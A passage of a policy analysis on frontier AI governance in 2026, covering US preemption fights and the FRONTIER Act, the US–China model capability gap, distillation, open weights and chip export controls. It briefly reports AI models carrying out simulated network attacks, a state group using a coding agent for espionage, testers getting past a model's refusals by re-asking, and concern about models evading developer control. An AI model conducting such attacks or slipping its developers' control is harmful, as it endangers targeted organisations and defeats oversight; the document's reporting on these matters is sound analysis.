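Congress had not preempted, or overridden, these laws by late November 2026. The industry has wanted preemption for some time, but an attempt to pass it failed in December 2025, the second failure that year. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the industry had used up much of its political capital and made President Trump, who had endorsed the effort, look weak.

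Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports.

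In July, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, separately proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's argument is strong because neither an executive order nor a policy statement is a statute, but no court had settled the matter.

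Lawsuits can lead a state to weaken its AI law even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but other states will have noticed them.

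The most important attempts are now in the House of Representatives. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on some state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted too much. On that view, a country's first regulation of frontier AI could leave it with weaker protection than before.

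Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate companies that merely use AI, and protect children. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this provision was aimed at.

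In November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, a floor would let New York keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, which full preemption would eliminate. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another, such as a law with faster reporting but lower fines. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law protects people more, and the answer could determine how much power California keeps.

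### Lobbying, China and divided government

Companies can use their money and access to weaken or delay regulation. They have argued for a single national rulebook, which would save them from complying with many different laws, and a short, weak one would be easiest for developers to follow. But the industry has lost several times, including in the Senate and in Connecticut (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Transformer judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections, while groups that favour AI safety did well. Regulation can therefore pass despite the industry's campaign money, though politicians may still fear that money after one bad election for the industry.

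Fear of losing to China may be harder to overcome because people with no financial interest in AI share it. They worry that American rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. The June directive was a small test of this. Bove writes that when Anthropic's models returned, the frontier looked much as it had two weeks earlier. American developers also had some lead over Chinese ones. In July, British and American government testers compared leading models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and China's Kimi K3 reached step 17, although the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability.

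That lead makes it hard to argue that the United States must avoid even a brief delay to fix a safety problem. It does much less to rebut the same argument against a year-long pause. The similar results in the Amazon case also support a narrower version of the worry, because withdrawing one American model does little good if attackers can use a Chinese one instead.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, while Trump remains president. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that many of the new members want strict AI regulation, but that any bill has to survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes divided government as a chance to pass a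 modest law.

Divided government also protects the state laws, since a Democratic House is unlikely to agree to preempt them without concessions. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. In one possible bargain, the White House and the industry would get some preemption, and Democrats would get binding rules for frontier developers. Whether such a bargain would reduce risk depends on the details that Bullock objected to.

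Some powers do not need both parties to agree. Congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do so (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The executive branch can send another letter like the one to Anthropic without asking Congress. An elected majority that favors regulation therefore does not control this executive power, which is the fastest, and the officials who do control it may not want regulation.

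### Having power and using it to reduce risk

According to Bullock, administration officials dismissed national security risks from AI for months, but their attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation with developers on new models, and the directive followed ten days later. Such fast changes make the government hard to predict, but they also suggest that new evidence of a danger can move federal policy within months.

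The same government can use its power in ways that have little to do with catastrophic risk, or that increase it. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to punish it for keeping limits on the military use of its model. People disagree about whether those limits were wise, but a developer watching the dispute could reasonably conclude that it might lose government business because of its own safety rules.

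The US government has also used its strongest tool only against foreigners' misuse of AI hacking abilities. It has taken no comparable action over loss of control of a model. A letter about exports would be a poor response to that danger, and the government has no obvious substitute. The June directive is therefore less reassuring about loss of control than about cyberattacks.

The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such risks include a model evading its developer's control. A provisional order could take effect on a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate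 violations would be a crime.

These orders would be more predictable than the letter to Anthropic. The secretary would have to state the basis for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Anthropic had asked for something similar in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, giving the government a clearer power but less freedom to improvise.

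The bill's weakest part may be its standard for acceptable risk. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire an independent organisation to assess whether their precautions were good enough. The precautions would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases and transform the economy could claim enormous benefits, and an assessor who believed it might accept a considerable chance of disaster.

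LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, which is a good start for a bill that needs a Republican president's signature. But the House only referred it to committee in July. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

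## China as the second developer of frontier models

The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai build some of the strongest models outside the United States. American officials would struggle to enforce a safety law against them because they are based in China. These companies are months behind the frontier, though estimates of the exact gap vary. China would matter much less for catastrophic risk if they were years behind.

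### The gap in capability

Most testers take a Chinese model's score and look up when an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general benchmarks from the company Artificial Analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, and CAISI used its own tests.

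Others have measured hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a second Epoch AI index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.

| Skills | Tester | Date (2026) | Chinese model | Months behind |
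|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| General | scaling01 | July | Kimi K3 | 4 to 5 |
| General | CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Hacking | AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |
| Hacking | Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Hacking | AISI | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |

Moonshot makes the Kimi models and Z.ai makes the GLM models. Every model in the table is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The December figure for hacking is the time from Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to Moonshot's publication of the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

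The measures give different results partly because they test different skills. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind in July on Artificial Analysis's main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Tasks for AI agents and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is strong at coding. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of skills and accounts for each test's difficulty.

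Companies also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. But scaling01 points out that none of the 35 tested hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry, which matter most for misuse.

Stanford's latest AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small difference in scores can still take months to close, because the tasks left near the top of a scale are usually the hardest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks. If a test is old enough, nearly every recent model gets nearly full marks, and the gap disappears from the scores.

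The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime. All these measures rely on public release dates, so they may understate the American lead. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

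In July, a joint British and American test found a larger gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models than the general benchmarks suggested (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In the first of the test's two tasks, models had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

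The second task was the simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best American models. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company. The testers concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network.

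Recent results suggest that the best Chinese models trail the leading models by about three months on general benchmarks and five to seven months on hacking. Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023 and had never been less than four, so the gap may have narrowed a little.

### How much comes from distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it with American models, against the terms of use.

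In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent requests through proxies to get around geographic restrictions. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

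It is less clear how much distillation helps. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing distillation attacks to Chinese companies, and scaling01 thinks distillation explains at least some of China's progress, but says its extent and its benefit to Chinese models are unknown. Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, according to scaling01. Distillation could explain this, but it is also easier to reproduce known methods than to discover new ones, and Chinese companies may train specifically for well-known benchmarks.

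The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak hacking results. The safeguards on American models may block the answers that a copier would need. K3.1 Pro's much better results a few months later fit this explanation less well.

How much Chinese companies copy American models matters for American regulation. If they mostly copy, a pause in American releases would soon slow them down too, and American developers could widen the gap by guarding access to their models. If they mostly rely on their own research, they would keep advancing during a pause. So if the security agencies are right that Chinese companies mostly copy, regulation is less likely to give China the lead.

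### How a close follower affects risk

A follower gives the leader a reason not to slow down, and the reason is stronger when the gap is small. Suppose an American company wants to spend two months fixing a safety problem. The delay would use up two-thirds of a three-month lead but less than a quarter of a nine-month one.

A company deciding whether to pause cares more about how long the follower will take to reach its level than about when it passed the follower's current level. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Mythos Preview's general ability about nine months after its April announcement, with a range of roughly 6.6 to 12.5 months. Nine months is nearly twice the gap that scaling01 measured by looking backwards. Moonshot may have caught up faster in hacking, since K3.1 Pro came out six and a half months after Mythos Preview and matched Mythos 5 in some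 tests.

Compute is also an advantage. About 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so Chinese companies could run fewer copies of an equally capable model than US companies could. But politicians who read that the countries are 2.7 percent apart may decide that a pause is too dangerous without considering any of this.

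China also affects risk because its developers publish model weights. AISI explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once people have copies. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers where nobody can monitor them.

In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been able to monitor its use and notice the spying.

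The capability gap determines how soon a dangerous skill becomes available to everyone. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5 for 18 days. Less than five months later, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well in AISI's three simulations. AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability of open models has risen, so the danger can grow even if the gap does not.

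Defenders can use the delay to prepare, but the time they need depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Preparing hospitals and vaccines for an engineered disease would probably take years. For that threat, a seven-month gap is not much better than a three-month one, and it matters more whether a company publishes the weights at all.

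American companies also publish model weights. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, compared with 93 for K3.1 Pro. If China stopped all open releases, a given level of general capability would become freely available about 84 days later. This rough estimate suggests that Chinese restrictions alone would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but not prevent it.

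Open models also have benefits. Researchers can study their internals, and organisations can use them without sending data to a foreign company. The Decoder notes that open-weight models helped the AI company Hugging Face fend off an attack by OpenAI's models in July.

### What the Chinese government can do

China's main legal tool is registration. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can therefore keep a model off the domestic market, a general power that no American agency has.

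However, the rules were not designed to address catastrophic risk. They exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they do not clearly cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. It is also unclear how far they restrict publishing weights for foreigners to download.

The safety standards also focus mostly on what a model writes. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, listed 31 risks for generative AI services, most of which concern content, such as text that violates "core socialist values", discriminates or infringes copyright. A company that controls such content effectively has some of the staff and procedures it would need to test for dangerous capabilities. But it would still need to run those tests, because a model that avoids every forbidden political topic may be able to help someone break into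 a power station.

China has begun to address larger dangers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a 2026 commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a TC260 framework with a separate tier for models trained with about 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that California uses. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, produced a second framework that calls for testing for extreme risks before release.

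GCSP treats these documents as evidence that the major powers are starting to agree. That is reasonable as a description of the powers' concerns, but both frameworks are guidance. A company that ignores them does not face the penalties it would for offering an unregistered chatbot. California's law is binding, though it is narrower in some ways.

The government can also influence companies without a specific law. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Moonshot may soon be in a similar position. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and Chinese companies need to file such plans with the securities regulator. If Beijing decided that open-weight releases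 threatened national security, it could probably stop them within weeks.

China's government has more power over its AI developers than most governments will ever have, but there is little evidence that it wants to use that power to slow them down. It has reasons not to, because open models win users abroad for Chinese companies and reduce other countries' dependence on American companies.

### How seriously officials and developers take the risk

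President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Such a statement gives officials permission to work on AI risks, but Xi didn't specify which ones to prioritize, and his speech was largely about developing AI faster and making China self-sufficient in it.

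Seventeen Chinese developers signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Moonshot's training of K3.1 Pro is better evidence of commitment to safety, because the company gave up some of the model's capability. State-run China Daily reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from parts of the model's training. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, while a comparable version without this restriction scored 90.5 percent.

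Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest standard, because a company that trails the leaders can meet it while releasing everything their models could do a few months earlier. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 suggests that this is roughly what happened. Still, Moonshot accepted a weaker product for the sake of safety when apparently no law required it to.

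Other evidence is less encouraging. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warned K3's users that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear. This leaves users to set limits on what the model does.

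American companies publish dangerous-capability tests more often than Chinese companies do, and scaling01 guesses that the real gap between the two countries' models could be about a month longer than it appears because American companies test safety more thoroughly. If so, China appears closer partly because its companies do less safety testing.

### What outsiders can change

Most advocacy methods that work in Canada or the United States are unavailable in China. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit must either register an office with the police and find an approved Chinese organisation to supervise it, or work through a Chinese partner on temporary projects. The law forbids foreign non-profits to take part in or fund political activities. Chinese organisations may not accept money for activities from foreign groups that have not registered or filed a temporary project.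 ControlAI's programme of briefing lawmakers and advertising to voters would therefore be illegal in China. It would also be ineffective, because Chinese voters cannot replace the leadership.

The people who can work directly on reducing AI risk in China are mostly Chinese citizens. Civil servants must be Chinese nationals, and an outsider without fluent Mandarin and good personal contacts would struggle to follow the policy debate, let alone influence it. A Chinese researcher at a university, a company or an organisation like Concordia has a much better chance. Foreigners can contribute technical research that Chinese developers find useful, or meet their counterparts at conferences. Either may make it harder for an American to get a government job later, because close foreign contacts can complicate a security clearance.

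Chinese and Western scientists have reached agreement in unofficial dialogues. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading researchers from both sides proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Scientists like Yao advise officials and train the engineers who join Chinese AI companies.

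No government has adopted the red lines as law. Chinese policy documents later discussed loss of control more, but it is hard to know whether the dialogues caused this. Chinese scientists read the same research as scientists elsewhere and may have persuaded their government without foreign help.

Official talks have achieved little so far. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was worthwhile, but it included no inspections or penalties and did not restrict how anyone builds AI.

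The most recent attempt addresses catastrophic risk more directly. GCSP reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with open-weight releases, which anyone can download, including terrorists. Six months after Bessent's announcement, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. By then, US agencies had publicly accused Moonshot of industrial-scale distillation.

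People who think China deserves much more attention can point out that it is the only country besides the United States with both developers near the frontier and a government that has direct power over them. Any American slowdown is easier to defend if Chinese companies slow down too. Few Western safety organisations seem to work on China, so useful projects may remain undone. A small number of Chinese officials can change policy quickly, so even a tiny chance of giving them a good idea at the right moment could be worth more than hundreds of meetings with legislators in countries without a frontier developer.

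The opposing argument is that outsiders can do almost nothing to create that chance. They cannot lobby openly and rarely learn why a policy changed, so they can't tell which projects work. Foreign money may do harm if it makes Chinese safety researchers look like agents of a rival trying to hold China back. On this view, the best way to influence China is to work in the United States, where officials decide whether to negotiate with Beijing and developers can make distillation harder.

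Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different people. A Western campaign group has little reason to open an office in Beijing, but a Mandarin-speaking machine learning researcher who can work with Chinese developers has a rare opportunity. Safeguards that still work after a model's weights are released would be an especially good research subject, because Moonshot has already shown some willingness to limit what it publishes, and companies could adopt a better technique from one another without a treaty or a new law.

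## Control of chips and data centres

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, partly because foreign governments restrict which chips and machines they can buy. An AI chip depends on work in at least five countries, and a government that can hold up one of those steps has some power over every developer that needs the chip. This power may last longer than a lead in models, because Moonshot needs months to match an American model, whereas China has spent many years trying to match the companies behind the most advanced chips.

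### From design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia sells about 90 percent of data-centre graphics processors, the most common type of AI chip, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nvidia has no chip factories and orders its chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating.

TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML builds in the Netherlands with German mirrors and an American light source. Japanese companies supply much of the other equipment and materials TSMC's factories need. They make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, and Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that applies it.

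The logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron is the third large supplier. TSMC then joins the logic and memory into one package, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The data company Chmura calculates that 94 percent of American graphics processor imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026. The last step is the data centre, for which the host country provides land, electricity and permits.

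China also supplies American chipmakers. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of their equipment and materials at just over 5 percent, but its share of the rare earths needed for chipmaking at about 90 percent. The second figure matters more, because a factory cannot replace a missing essential material with more of the others.

Most steps in the supply chain are not chokepoints. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. A supplier with few competitors has real power only if buyers have no substitute and a new supplier would need years to catch up. EUV machines meet both conditions. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy them, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's until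 at least 2030.

A chokepoint does not always give the local government control. Liu and Turobov count nine elements supplied by companies headquartered in Switzerland, but only one element produced in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one element supplied by Vietnamese companies and four produced in Vietnam. Vietnam could close a foreign-owned factory, but it could not make the owner build another. ASML and TSMC give their governments an unusually strong position because each company has its headquarters and most important production in the same country.

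### Where the compute is, who owns it and who uses it

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch combined customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records give better information about a shipment's cost than about the speed of its chips, so converting them to compute requires assumptions about which chips crossed the border.

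In an older estimate, from May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity of known AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent. But these clusters made up only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so China's drop from 15 to 10 percent between the two estimates doesn't mean that it lost ground. More importantly, two quite different methods put the American share between 70 and 75 percent.

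Both estimates count chips by location. The United States' share is even larger when chips are counted by owner, because American companies own data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. xAI owned roughly another 3 percent.

Counting chips by user gives different results again. Most frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks rent their chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) found that these developers used less than half of the world's AI compute in May, though Anthropic and OpenAI could quickly increase their share. Much of the rest runs ordinary products such as web search. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so counting by user raises China's share and lowers the share of the countries where the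 chips are.

| What is counted | Latest estimate | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United States 72%, China about 10% | Malaysia and the Gulf states get credit for foreign companies' chips |
| Ownership | Five American companies 71% | The United States rises and host countries fall |
| Use | No reliable national shares | China rises because of the chips it rents abroad |

Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can cut off the electricity, Singapore can regulate the owner, and China can regulate the developer. The United States might also have power over both companies' supply of chips, even though it isn't a party to the arrangement.

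Who uses the chips is the best measure for catastrophic risk, because the user decides what to train. It is also the hardest to determine, since cloud companies rarely publish customer lists. The United States comes first on all of these measures, and China probably comes second by both use and location. The order of the other countries depends heavily on the measure.

### A ranking that put the UAE second

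Compute figures can be badly wrong. A widely copied ranking from 2025, in the version on the chart website Voronoi, puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world with more than 23 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as numbers of Nvidia H100s. Later estimates for the whole world are lower than that. Stanford's AI Index put the total at 17.1 million, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported just over 15 million in January 2026.

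The problem is visible in the list's own figures. The list gives each country's compute and number of chips, and dividing compute by the number of chips shows how powerful the average chip would have to be.

| Country | Chips | H100-equivalents listed | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.7 million | 39.6 million | 7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 188,000 | 23 million | 122 |
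| Saudi Arabia | 54,000 | 7 million | 130 |
| South Korea | 20,000 | 5.1 million | About 250 |
| China | 628,000 | 400,000 | 0.6 |

No chips that powerful exist. The average Nvidia chip in 2026 has the computing power of about four H100s, according to Epoch AI. The implied electricity use is also implausible. The Decoder reports that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City. At that rate, the UAE's AI chips alone would use three times as much power as the city.

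The most likely explanation is that the list counts unbuilt data centres. Epoch's database of clusters includes planned sites as well as existing ones, and Federal Reserve (2026) staff used it to chart planned expansion up to 2030. The UAE had announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025. A total of every entry would include such a project's compute, while the chip count might cover only sites with a known number of chips. That would produce this kind of mismatch, but it does not prove that this happened.

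Counting plans would also explain why China ranks below India. The Federal Reserve left China off its chart of future clusters because so little about Chinese projects is public. A list that includes plans therefore favours governments that announce large projects over those that keep them quiet. A funder who relied on this list might have chosen Abu Dhabi over Beijing, although China probably had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, five times the listed figure.

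### How American law reaches foreign chips

The United States' control over the chip supply chain extends beyond its own factories. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology. TSMC's factories use American tools and software, so TSMC needs an American licence to sell certain chips to certain customers, even when neither the chip nor the customer enters the United States. If TSMC disobeyed, the United States could cut off its access to the tools. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, after the United States extended the rule in 2020.

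Since October 2022, American controls have covered advanced AI chips in general. The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted the whole world into tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none.
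- Everyone else faced limits. The basic national allowance was about 50,000 H100s in total up to 2027, although trusted companies and governments that signed agreements with Washington could get more.

The middle group included the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India, Israel and Switzerland. It also included Poland and Greece, so the framework split the EU's common market. American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. The tiers reflected how much Washington trusted a country, and being in the top tier gave a government no influence over a developer.

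The framework never took full effect. Companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The government did not formally withdraw it until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The withdrawal also abolished the framework's export category for model weights, five months after the government had used export law against two of Anthropic's models.

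In between, the administration loosened the controls on China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes its December 2025 plan to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. By May 2026, officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if most of the chips were H200s, delivering them all could increase China's compute by about 40 percent from its end-2025 level.

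The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports to China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides compute equal to more than about 760 H100s to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. That is a tiny amount by the standards of frontier developers. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. In two years, Washington moved Malaysia from a proposed cap to no cap and then to a licence requirement.

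### What China can make for itself

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its best estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Huawei would produce only 6 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

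Memory is the main reason. Epoch estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that a Chinese company can make in large quantities, and another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The remaining 510,000, about a third of the total, depend on foreign HBM from Huawei's stockpile or from smugglers. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

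These figures compare theoretical speeds, and the gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. But Huawei's chips are cheaper. If its newest one costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much calculation as a dollar spent on Huawei's chip, a much smaller advantage than the B300's lead in speed. Huawei also links 384 chips into one system, so a Chinese developer can partly compensate for weak chips by using more of them, if it can get them. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

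Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to trace chips through the economy and model the effects of a crisis over Taiwan or a break in trade. The estimate covers semiconductors in general, so it is more useful for judging which government could better withstand a trade war than for predicting who could train the next frontier model. It suggests that China would suffer more than the United States from a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories.

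Whether controls reduce catastrophic risk is disputed. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, Anthropic and others defend them as a way to slow China, so that the United States can slow down too without falling behind. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others reply that tighter controls encourage China to replace American chips, and that a China dependent on American compute would be easier to influence.

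Rhodium modelled both policies by comparing the compute in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement would increase the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If the US government instead let Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the advantage would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

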